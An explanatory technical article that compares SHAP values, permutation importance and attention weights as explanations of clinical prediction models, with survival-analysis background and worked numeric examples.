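# SHAP, permutation importance and attention weights as explanations of clinical prediction models

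## Clinical prediction models and three ways to explain them

A clinical prediction model estimates a probability for one patient from recorded data. Diagnostic models estimate whether the patient has a condition now, such as pneumonia, and prognostic models estimate whether something will happen later, such as death within a month. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the guideline for reporting such models, lists well-known examples, including the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease, the Gail model for breast cancer and FRAX for fractures. Researchers publish thousands of new models a year, and most US hospitals now run some inside their electronic records.

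Many older models are short formulas, and a doctor can see from the formula how much smoking or age adds to the score. Nobody can do that with a neural network or a model that averages several hundred decision trees, so researchers use other methods to rank the inputs. Each input, such as age or a lactate result, is called a feature. An attribution is the number a method assigns to a feature to express its part in a prediction. Three common sources of attributions are SHAP values, permutation importance and attention weights.

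The three methods are not equally common. Of the surgical risk studies that *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) reviewed, 56 (29.5%) used any explanation method. Among these, 26 used SHAP and only 3 used perturbation-based importance, the family that includes permutation importance. Another 16 used impurity-based importance, a by-product of training tree models. Papers often call both impurity-based and permutation importance "feature importance", though they are different quantities.

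### What the models take in and put out

In the simplest case, the model's input is a table with one row per patient. Clinicians order the Sepsis ImmunoScore when a serious infection seems possible, to test for sepsis, the body's dangerous, disordered response to infection. The test uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on up to 22 features, including blood pressure, temperature, platelet count and creatinine. It reports a probability of sepsis and one of four risk categories, and displays the measurements that weighed most in the score. Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026) tested it on 6,027 patients at seven US hospital sites in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*. Its AUC, the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than a patient without it, was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for SOFA, a standard bedside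 score of organ failure. Several of the investigators work for Prenosis, the company that makes the test.

Intensive care data track each patient over time instead of giving one row per patient. The sepsis case study in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) covers 123,413 stays and about 6.4 million hourly measurements, or roughly 52 hours per stay. Its models use 24 hours of data to predict whether sepsis will begin within the next six. Each hour has 7 vital signs and 41 laboratory measurements, while age, sex, height and weight stay fixed, so one prediction can rest on 48 × 24 + 4 = 1,156 numbers. *SepsisLens* (2026) points out that staff may record vital signs often but order laboratory tests only occasionally, and some tests never. Software therefore has to fill in many of the numbers, for instance by carrying the last value forward. A feature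 here is one measurement followed over time. Lactate, for example, is one feature made up of 24 numbers, and an explanation may rank features, hours or single readings.

A survival model predicts whether and when an event will happen. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2024) uses records of breast cancer recurrence from a German study group. For each woman, a survival model produces a curve showing the probability that the cancer has not yet come back at each time after the start of follow-up.

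*DeepAISE* (2019) introduced a system that gives intensive-care staff a new sepsis risk score every hour. It combines a survival model with a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the patient from one hour to the next. According to the overview *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, the system uses 65 variables and lists each patient's main risk factors alongside the score.

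### The vocabulary of survival

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a patient has not had the event by time t. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) followed 825 women with ovarian cancer in Edinburgh and estimated that 29% were alive five years after diagnosis, so S(5 years) was 0.29. This estimate is for the whole group, but a survival model predicts a curve for each patient. The Cox model, the standard choice for decades, does this by raising a baseline curve to a power that depends on the patient's features. If the Edinburgh curve is the baseline, a woman whose features double her hazard has a five-year survival probability of 0.29², or about 8%.

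The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at a given time among patients who have not yet had it. If 5 of 100 patients die in the first month, the hazard that month is about 5%. If 2 of the remaining 95 die in the second, the hazard falls to about 2% and survival falls to 93%. Survival and the hazard can each be calculated from the other, because S(t) = e^(−H(t)), where S(t) is survival to time t and H(t) is the hazard added up to time t. A constant hazard of 0.05 per month therefore leaves e^(−0.6), or 55%, of patients alive after a year. In Edinburgh the hazard was high in the first year, when about a third of the women died, and lower afterwards.

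Censoring means that follow-up ends before the event is seen. The Edinburgh follow-up stopped at the end of December 2000, so if a woman was diagnosed in December 1999 and was still alive at that point, we know only that she survived at least a year. Standard methods assume that censored patients would have fared like those who are still followed. Clark and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if patients leave a trial because they are getting worse.

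Two measures of model quality matter later because they also define "error" for methods that measure a loss of accuracy. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome. If a model gives one patient a 0.9 chance of surviving the year and she survives, and gives another a 0.6 chance and he dies, the squared gaps are 0.01 and 0.36, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.185. A lower score is better. When some patients are censored, statisticians usually give extra weight to those with known outcomes to make up for the missing ones.

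The concordance index, or C-index, is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model puts in the right order of risk. Suppose Ann dies in month 2, Ben drops out of follow-up in month 5, Carl dies in month 8 and Dora is alive at month 12. Nobody can tell whether Ben outlived Carl or Dora, so those two pairs do not count, which leaves four. If the model ranks Ann as most at risk, followed by Dora, Carl and Ben, it wrongly puts Dora above Carl but orders the other three pairs correctly, so the C-index is 0.75.

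A model can rank patients well and still give wrong probabilities. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that a model whose predicted event times are all twice the true ones still ranks patients correctly. da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, report a similar problem in a model of hard-drive failure. Its published C-index, which measures ranking, was 0.958, but its probabilities failed a formal test of calibration. The test checked whether they matched how often drives failed, using the data on which the model had been fitted. *DynSurvX* (2026) reports both the C-index and the Brier score, which assesses the probabilities themselves, for survival predictions that are updated as new data arrive.

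### One imagined patient, three sets of numbers

SHAP takes a single prediction and divides its difference from the average prediction among the features, so that the shares add up exactly to that difference. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among a group of patients and measures how much the model's error rises. Attention weights are part of the model itself, and only some neural networks have them. They are non-negative numbers that set how much each position in a sequence counts when the network takes a weighted average.

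A hypothetical sepsis network has an attention layer and five features. Each reading of each feature is one position in the input sequence. The network's average predicted risk is 10%, and for one patient it predicts 30%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Feature | This patient's readings in 24 hours | SHAP value, this patient (percentage points) | Permutation importance, 5,000 patients (rise in Brier score) | Attention weight, this patient (summed over readings) |
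|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 2 | +11 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| Respiratory rate | 24 | +6 | 0.009 | 0.25 |
| Creatinine | 2 | +5 | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| Temperature | 6 | −3 | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| Heart rate | 24 | +1 | 0.006 | 0.41 |

Each column ranks a different feature first, though all three are calculated correctly. Lactate leads the SHAP column because this patient's lactate is very high. The five SHAP shares add up to the 20 percentage points between 10% and 30%. Lactate ranks lower in the permutation column because few of the 5,000 patients have a raised lactate, so shuffling it worsens few predictions. Heart rate leads the attention column largely because its weight is summed over 24 readings. Per reading, lactate gets 0.05 and heart rate about 0.017, so lactate ranks above heart rate. In many networks each position is a whole hour, so the attention weights rank hours and cannot rank features.

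### Four questions

A clinician looking at that table might want to know any of four things.

- Why did this patient get this score? SHAP addresses this one.
- Which data does the model need to be accurate? This is what permutation importance measures, for a group of patients.
- Where did the network look? Attention weights record this, if "look" means no more than the weight a position received in an average.
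- What would change the patient's outcome? None of the three methods is built to answer this.

Permutation importance and SHAP values are easy to confuse. SHAP values measure how far a feature moves the model's predictions, while permutation importance measures how much the model's performance depends on that feature. A feature can move predictions a long way without improving them, as happens when a model has fitted noise in its training data. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives clinical researchers a table that matches questions to methods, and it lists both permutation importance and a plot of SHAP values over many patients under the question of which variables matter most to the model's predictions. Software also encourages the confusion. *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026)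 uses a single package, PyCaret, to draw both kinds of plot, and PyCaret labels the permutation plot "feature importance".

The question about outcomes is probably the one patients care about most. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, describe a cardiologist who tells a patient that SCORE2, a European risk score, puts him at high risk of cardiovascular disease. He will want to know why, and what he can do about it. It is possible to work out which changes in his data would lower the model's estimate, but the same changes might not lower his risk, because the model learned which data go together with disease and didn't need to learn what causes it. In the imagined case, a drug that brings down a fever changes the temperature reading but doesn't treat the infection. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a real model, reported in 2015, that rated patients with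 asthma as less likely to suffer complications. These patients had done better because doctors treated them more aggressively. A perfectly accurate attribution would have shown asthma lowering the model's estimate of risk, and it would have been dangerous to treat patients with asthma less aggressively on that basis.

Some models do predict outcomes under a chosen treatment. Carriero and colleagues accept this but argue that the other variables' attributions still can't be read causally, because the assumptions behind a causal reading typically hold for at most one variable, usually the treatment. That seems right, and it applies equally to a plain regression whose coefficients are all visible.

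### Local and global explanations

An explanation can be local, covering one patient's prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour over many patients. SHAP values are local, though researchers often average their absolute values over a cohort to rank features globally. Attention weights are local, and researchers average them too. Permutation importance is global because it shuffles a feature's values across a group of patients. Part of the disagreement in the imagined table arises because it compares lactate's importance for one patient with its importance across 5,000. Averaging absolute SHAP values over the same 5,000 patients would remove that part, but SHAP would still measure how much lactate moves the prediction, while permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on it.

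The methods also differ in what they need from the model. SHAP and permutation importance need only its inputs and outputs (plus the true outcomes, for permutation importance), so they work on both random forests and neural networks. Attention weights exist only in networks with an attention layer, so all three methods can be compared on the same model only if it is one of these networks.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

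Mathematical proofs can establish what a method must do for every model of a given kind, for instance that SHAP values add up to the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction. They cannot show how often a theoretical problem occurs in hospital data. Because the correct explanation is not known for real data, researchers also use simulations, in which they write the rule that generates the patients and check whether a method recovers it. The results hold for that rule, but real physiology may follow a different one.

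Nobody knows the correct ranking of features for real patient records, so researchers test faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what changes the model's output. They usually use a deletion test. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the features that each method ranked as relevant, and separately those it ranked as irrelevant, and measured the drop in predicted probability on three tasks from intensive-care and hospital records. They also tested a random ranking, which a useful method should beat. A deletion test does not show whether the model's use of those features is medically sound. Its results can also mislead, because a record with its vital signs deleted may resemble no patient in the training data, and the model's output may be odd for that reason alone.

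Many studies report two or three methods side by side on the same data, which shows clearly that rankings differ but does little to explain why. *Ring-based Spatial Transformer* (2026), a study of pedestrian flow in cities, is a clear example from outside medicine. The zone within 100 metres ranked first by attention weight, but its features contributed little according to SHAP. The study does not settle the cause, but suggests that the two methods may measure different aspects of the model.

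Studies with clinicians measure what they understand, trust or decide after seeing an explanation. An unfaithful explanation can do well in these studies if it agrees with what the doctor already believed.

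## What a SHAP value measures

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a way to divide a joint profit among the people who earned it. Suppose a company knows how much it would earn with any group of its employees at work. Shapley's rule pays each employee the average amount by which the profit rises when that person joins a group. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought together several earlier uses of this rule in machine learning under the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. In SHAP, the features replace the employees, and the model's prediction for one patient replaces the profit.

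### The formula and its properties

The SHAP value of feature i, written φᵢ, is

φᵢ = Σ w(K) × [v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K)], with w(K) = |K|! (M − |K| − 1)! / M!

M is the number of features, and K is a set of features that does not include i. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty set. The value function v(K) is the model's prediction for this patient when only the features in K are known. The bracket is the change in that prediction when feature i is also known.

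The weight w(K) turns the sum into an average. If the features become known one at a time, in random order, w(K) is the probability that the features in K, and no others, come before i. With five features, the empty set has weight 1/5, each of the four single features 1/20, each of the six pairs 1/30, each of the four triples 1/20, and the set of all four other features 1/5. The weights for each set size add up to 1/5. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in the prediction when that feature becomes known, over all possible orders.

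Four properties single this rule out:

- The attributions sum to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction (efficiency, or local accuracy).
- Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same attribution (symmetry).
- A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero (dummy).
- If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs (linearity).

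Shapley proved that only one rule has all four properties. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list, which includes consistency, the requirement that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features. Any other method of the same additive form therefore violates consistency or the exact-sum property.

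The proof takes the value function v as given, so it does not establish which v to use. Two researchers who define v differently can get different SHAP values from the same model, and both sets will have all four properties.

### A model with two features

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.1 for a patient, and adds 0.4 if the patient has both high lactate and low blood pressure. Each sign is present in half of patients, independently of the other. A quarter of patients have both, so the average predicted risk is 0.1 + 0.4 × ¼ = 0.2.

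| Patient | v(nothing known) | v(lactate known) | v(blood pressure known) | v(both known) | SHAP, lactate | SHAP, blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate, low pressure | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| High lactate only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| Low pressure only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

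For the patient with both signs, learning lactate first raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.3, because the chance of low blood pressure is still one half. Learning blood pressure then raises it to 0.5. Lactate adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.15. Blood pressure has the same SHAP value by symmetry, and the two add up to 0.3, the difference between 0.2 and 0.5.

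The patient with high lactate but normal blood pressure has a risk of 0.1, which is 0.1 below the average. Lactate adds 0.1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, because normal blood pressure has already set the risk at 0.1. Lactate's SHAP value is the average of the two, +0.05. Blood pressure subtracts 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is −0.15.

That +0.05 is easy to misread, because lowering this patient's lactate would not change his risk, which is 0.1 at any lactate level. The positive share comes entirely from the order in which lactate is added before his blood pressure is known. The average risk of 0.2 is also a slightly odd point of comparison, since every patient in the example has a risk of 0.1 or 0.5. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) raises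 the general concern that people explain an outcome by contrasting it with what they expected, which may not be the average.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so a program that computes SHAP values has to replace the features it treats as unknown. It fills them in with values from background data, a set of other patients, and averages the resulting predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes the definition of v as often the most consequential choice in the calculation.

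Marginal SHAP fills in the unknown features regardless of the known ones, while conditional SHAP fills in values consistent with the known ones. The two agree when the features are independent, as in the example above, but in general they differ.

In an extreme case, a hospital stores the same lactate result in two columns, A and B, and the result is high in half of patients. A model uses only column A and predicts a risk of 0.3 if the value is high and 0.1 if it isn't, so the average prediction is 0.2. For a patient with high lactate, the prediction is 0.1 above average, and SHAP divides that difference between the two columns. Marginal SHAP draws A from random patients even when B is known, so knowing B never changes the expected prediction. Column A gets +0.10 and column B gets 0. Under conditional SHAP, a high value in B means that A must be high too, so the expected prediction reaches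 0.3 as soon as either column is known. Each column gets +0.05, even though the model never uses B.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally but assumed independent features to compute them, which gives the marginal version. Much of the later confusion probably comes from this assumption.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is right in general. Using data from 25,535 people in a US health survey, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) was not an input. Marginal SHAP gave BMI no credit, but conditional SHAP gave it some because BMI is correlated with features the model does use. That credit would mislead somebody checking which inputs drive the software, but it might help somebody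 checking whether the inputs act as a proxy for an excluded feature.

Their case for being "true to the model" rests on a loan model. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set them to the average one after another in that order. The predicted log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because a feature's marginal SHAP value in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what the test removes. Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026), in *DynSHAP*, note a similar bias in tests that replace deleted features with background data, since marginal SHAP replaces missing features in the same way.

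The case for being "true to the data" comes from genetics. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP found more of the 40 at every point in the list. The researcher here cares about the biology, and the lasso's choice among interchangeable genes is arbitrary.

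Each version also has a drawback. Marginal SHAP can combine one patient's weight with another's BMI to create an impossible patient, for whom the model's output may be arbitrary. Conditional SHAP requires estimating how the features depend on each other for every possible set of known features. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that hardly anyone else in the data will match a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Researchers therefore assume a bell-shaped distribution or train a second model to make up for the missing data, and it is hard to check how good either approximation is.

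### What clinical work says about the background

Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, think it is misleading to call marginal SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data". Suppose a model adds a cholesterol measure and a blood sugar measure with equal weight. In the cohort, cholesterol is spread evenly between −1 and 2 and blood sugar between 0 and 3, so their averages are 0.5 and 1.5. A patient with zero on both gets marginal SHAP values of −0.5 for cholesterol and −1.5 for blood sugar, even though the two measures have equal weight. Marginal SHAP therefore depends on the cohort as well as on the model. Conditional SHAP is not true to the data if the model fits the data poorly.

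Ter-Minassian and colleagues recommend choosing a version of SHAP according to the clinical question. For example, a model might recommend treatment on the basis of sex alone, in a population where men are more often eligible for surgery. Marginal SHAP assigns eligibility a value of zero and shows that the model relies on sex. Conditional SHAP attributes part of the prediction to eligibility, which makes the model look fairer than it is. Marginal SHAP is therefore the better check for this kind of bias, but a zero for sex doesn't prove fairness, because if the background data contain only men, sex gets zero for male patients even if the model treats women differently. For justifying a decision to a patient, Ter-Minassian and colleagues favour versions that add features only in orders where causes come before their effects. These versions need a causal diagram, and they warn against using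 them where medical knowledge is too limited to draw one.

SHAP values also depend on which patients are in the background, whether the calculation is marginal or conditional. If the background in the lactate and blood pressure example contains only patients with high lactate, the average risk becomes 0.3, and the patient with both signs gets 0 for lactate and +0.20 for blood pressure. The patient and the model are the same, but he is now compared with other patients whose lactate is high instead of with everyone.

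*Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) considers the common case where few patients have the outcome. If the background is mostly patients without it, the average prediction is low, so the gap between that average and the prediction for a patient with the outcome is large. The paper warns that this patient's SHAP values will probably be overestimates, and it recommends balancing the two groups. "Overestimate" seems too strong, since the values are correct for a comparison with the usual mix of patients. Balancing changes the comparison, and the new one may or may not be more useful on a ward. Either way, a published SHAP plot is hard to interpret if readers don't know who was in the background.

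### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

KernelSHAP works with any model. It takes many sets of known features and estimates v for each by averaging predictions over the background patients. It then fits a linear regression to these estimates, with each feature coded 1 if known and 0 if unknown. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with the right weights on the sets, the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Very small and very large sets get the most weight. With five features, a set of one or four has weight 0.2 and a set of two or three has weight 0.067.

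The number of sets doubles with each feature, which makes exact calculation difficult. The 22 features of the Sepsis ImmunoScore give about 4.2 million sets, so with 100 background patients, an exact calculation would take about 420 million predictions to explain one patient. KernelSHAP therefore samples the sets, and two runs can give slightly different answers. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared sampling schemes on three datasets. With 10 and with 79 features, KernelSHAP's error fell fastest when the program paired each sampled set with its complement. With 280 features, schemes that drew more samples for the features with the most variable effects did better.

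TreeSHAP is much faster but works only for decision trees and ensembles of them. Because of linearity, it can explain each tree separately and add up the results. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes a direct method whose running time grows as T × L × 2^M, for T trees with up to L leaves and M features. An earlier paper, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), had already reduced this to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the trees. For 500 trees with 64 leaves, depth 6 and 22 features, that is roughly 1.2 million steps instead of 134 billion.

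TreeSHAP has two versions. The interventional version computes marginal SHAP exactly for a chosen set of background patients, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of that set. The path-dependent version needs no background data. Where a tree splits on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training patients who went that way.

The path-dependent version can give different answers for two trees that make identical predictions. If 80% of patients with high lactate in the earlier example have low blood pressure, and 20% of the others do, the average risk becomes 0.26. For a patient with both signs, that leaves 0.24 to divide between the two features. Marginal and conditional SHAP both give +0.12 to each. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives lactate +0.18 and blood pressure +0.06 if the tree splits on lactate first, and the reverse if it splits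 on blood pressure first. This happens because the patient counts in the lower branches reflect the correlation, but those at the top split do not.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) demonstrates the same fault with two fitted trees, whose top-ranked features differ for a sizeable share of the data. It also shows that the path-dependent values approach neither the marginal nor the conditional ones, even with very large datasets. Chen, Covert and colleagues criticise the path-dependent values more mildly, as a biased estimate of conditional SHAP. The interventional version seems safer if the background dataset is large, because its squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of patients in that dataset.

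### Probability or log-odds

Logistic regression and most boosted trees add up effects on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), then convert the total to a probability p. SHAP can divide up either the log-odds or the probability, and the choice can change how the features rank.

Suppose a model starts from log-odds of −3 and adds 2 for raised creatinine, which half of patients have, and 1 for low platelets, which one in ten have, independently of creatinine. A patient with both has log-odds of 0, a probability of 50%. On the log-odds scale, this patient's SHAP values are +1.0 for creatinine and +0.9 for platelets. On the probability scale, they are +15.5 percentage points for creatinine and +17.2 for platelets, so platelets rank first. The probability scale also adds an interaction that the model's formula lacks, because a step of 1 in log-odds raises a risk of 1% to 2.7% but a risk of 50% to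 73%.

Averaging log-odds and then converting the result to a probability generally gives a different result from averaging the probabilities. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of log-odds that are 0 or 4 with equal chance. The average is 2, which converts to a probability of 88%, but the average of the two probabilities is 74%. In *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove a related result, that a Cox model with no interactions on the log-hazard scale has interactions when its output is a survival probability.

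*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) argues for probabilities over log-odds, because equal steps in log-odds can mean unequal changes in risk. Probabilities suit a clinician well, since the shares then add up to the risk shown on the screen. A developer checking what the model learned may prefer log-odds, which keep the model's additive structure visible.

### From local values to a global ranking

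Global rankings usually order features by average absolute SHAP value. Taking absolute values discards the direction of each effect, and averaging discards how the effect varies across patients. For example, a feature that adds 30 percentage points to the predicted risk of one patient in a hundred and subtracts 0.3 from everyone else's has an average absolute value of about 0.6 points. It ranks below a feature that moves every patient's risk by one point, though it may matter far more for that one patient in a hundred.

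In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) compared this average with three other summaries: the full range of a feature's SHAP values, the range without the top and bottom 5%, and how often the feature was among a person's top three. In a model of who earns over $50,000 a year, capital gains ranked third by average but were in the top three for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower average (0.43 against 0.73) but were in the top three for 34%. In a survival model built on US health survey data, red blood cell count had a wide range of SHAP values but did not rank highly once the extremes were removed, which suggests that a few unusual people accounted for the wide range.

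They then interviewed seven developers, who saw the usual ranking first and all four rankings later. The developers became less sure of what the models had learned, and some found problems in the data. One noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person and probably reflects missing or mistyped values. Several worried that comparing four rankings would take too long.

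### Objections and replies

Kumar and colleagues see no good choice between marginal and conditional SHAP. Marginal SHAP depends on how the model behaves for patients who could not exist, and people can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who made explanations look fair by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP generates.

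Conditional SHAP, however, depends on how many columns describe the same thing. In the first version of the lactate example, the features are independent. If lactate is recorded twice there, the SHAP value for blood pressure rises from +0.15 to about +0.17 for the patient with both signs, and the two lactate columns split about +0.13 equally, although the patient and the predictions are unchanged. Hospital records contain many near-duplicates, such as haemoglobin and haematocrit.

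Chen, Covert and colleagues reply that correlation causes problems for every measure of importance, including ordinary regression coefficients, and that each version of SHAP is sound for its own purpose. That is a fair answer to the complaint that there are two versions. It is a weaker answer to the objection about impossible patients, because marginal SHAP explanations still depend on them even when there is good reason to use that version.

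A second objection is that SHAP values can mislead when features interact. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies together independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, even if one value is far larger than the others. Similarly, in the lactate example, restoring normal blood pressure would lower the model's estimate by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1, although a doctor who sees +0.15 for low blood pressure might expect it to fall by only 0.15. Correcting the lactate after that would not change the estimate further.

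One remedy is to report interactions separately. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) also states that single Shapley values cannot reveal synergy or redundancy, and describes extensions that add terms for pairs and larger groups. For the patient with both signs, these extensions give +0.10 to lactate, +0.10 to blood pressure and +0.10 to the pair. Ordinary SHAP splits the pair's term equally, so each sign gets +0.15. Reporting the pairs makes the explanation longer, since 22 features make 231 pairs.

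Even in a model with one feature, a SHAP value can mislead someone who wants to act on it. Kumar and colleagues give the score 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies around zero and the average score is 0. The score is highest at x = 1, so raising x from there lowers it. Yet a person with x = 1 has a SHAP value of +2, which could be mistaken for a reason to raise x.

The most radical criticism comes from papers in formal logic, which call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of the patient's values that fixes the prediction whatever the other values are. By this definition, lactate is irrelevant for the patient with high lactate and normal blood pressure, because normal blood pressure alone fixes the risk at 0.1. SHAP still gives lactate +0.05. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists a nonzero score for an irrelevant feature as one of several possible failures.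 The worst is when a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs.

Later papers in the same line of work attribute these failures to the value function and keep Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) sets out conditions that a value function must meet to avoid them. *The Explanation Game* (2025) replaces the usual value function with one inspired by those common in game theory. If, as in a vote, a set of features is worth 1 when it settles the prediction and 0 otherwise, the patient's normal blood pressure gets a score of 1 and his lactate gets 0, which matches the definition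 of relevance. But the scores no longer add up to a difference in risk, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* finds its proposed functions at least as hard to compute as the old ones.

A feature is relevant under the logical definition if it helps to guarantee the prediction, whereas it has a large SHAP value if knowing it shifts the expected prediction a lot. The failures therefore matter mainly to readers who take a SHAP ranking as a list of the features the prediction depended on, as many do. The proofs show that functions with these failures exist, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common they are.

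## What permutation importance measures and why it can contradict SHAP

Unlike SHAP, permutation importance works only on patients whose outcomes are known, because it measures a loss of accuracy.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on a group of patients with known outcomes and calculate its error, for example the Brier score.
2. Shuffle one feature's column. If the feature is lactate, each patient now has a randomly chosen patient's lactate but keeps their own age, blood pressure and everything else.
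3. Run the same model on the altered data and calculate the error again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles and average the errors.
5. Subtract the original error from this average, restore the column and start on the next feature.

The importance of feature j is therefore

Iⱼ = (1/K) Σₖ eⱼₖ − e

where e is the original error, K is the number of shuffles, and eⱼₖ is the error after the k-th shuffle of feature j. For a measure where higher is better, such as AUC, the subtraction runs the other way.

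Shuffling lactate leaves the number of high values in the group unchanged but breaks the link between lactate and the outcome, as intended. It also breaks the link between lactate and the other features, which causes most of the method's problems.

Permutation importance takes little computation because it doesn't require retraining the model. For the 22 features and 6,027 patients of the Sepsis ImmunoScore study, 30 shuffles per feature would take about 4 million predictions, while exact SHAP values for a single patient would take about 420 million.

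Leo Breiman introduced the method in *Random Forests* (2001) to examine a forest of decision trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the data that leaves out about a third of the cases. Breiman shuffled a variable's values among the cases each tree had not learned from, ran those cases through the tree, and then combined the votes of all the trees. The variable's importance was the resulting percentage increase in the misclassification rate. In data on 435 members of the US Congress, shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error in predicting members' party. A forest trained on that issue alone was wrong 4.3% of the time, about the same as a forest trained on all 16 issues.

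In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) extended the idea to any model and called it "model reliance". They divide the two errors instead of subtracting them, though they note that many of their results also hold for the difference. A ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. The ratio can fall below 1 if, for example, the model treats a feature as raising the risk when it really lowers it, because shuffled values then cause less error than the true ones.

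### A feature that moves predictions without improving them

Suppose half of patients have high lactate, and the event occurs in 40% of them and 10% of the rest. A model predicts a risk of 0.05, plus 0.3 if lactate is high, plus 0.1 if the patient's ward code is 1. The ward code is assigned by coin toss, so it is unrelated to the outcome. The average prediction is 0.25, and each row of the table covers a quarter of patients.

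| Patients | True risk | Prediction | SHAP, lactate | SHAP, ward code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate, ward 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| High lactate, ward 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Normal lactate, ward 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Normal lactate, ward 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

The average absolute SHAP value is 0.15 for lactate and 0.05 for the ward code, so by this measure the ward code is a third as important as lactate.

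The model's Brier score is 0.1675. Even a model that gave every patient their true risk would score 0.165 (the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9). The other 0.0025 comes from the ward code, which shifts every prediction 0.05 away from the true risk (0.05² = 0.0025).

Shuffling lactate gives half of the patients the wrong value, which moves their predictions by 0.3. This adds half of 0.3², or 0.045, to the Brier score, which rises from 0.1675 to 0.2125. The ward code is random, so shuffling it leaves every prediction 0.05 away from the true risk. The Brier score stays at 0.1675, and the permutation importance of the ward code is exactly 0.

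Both results are correct, since SHAP measures how much a feature contributes to the model's predictions and permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on that feature. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of cooperation in groups, reports both measures for this reason and notes that SHAP also gives the direction of the effect.

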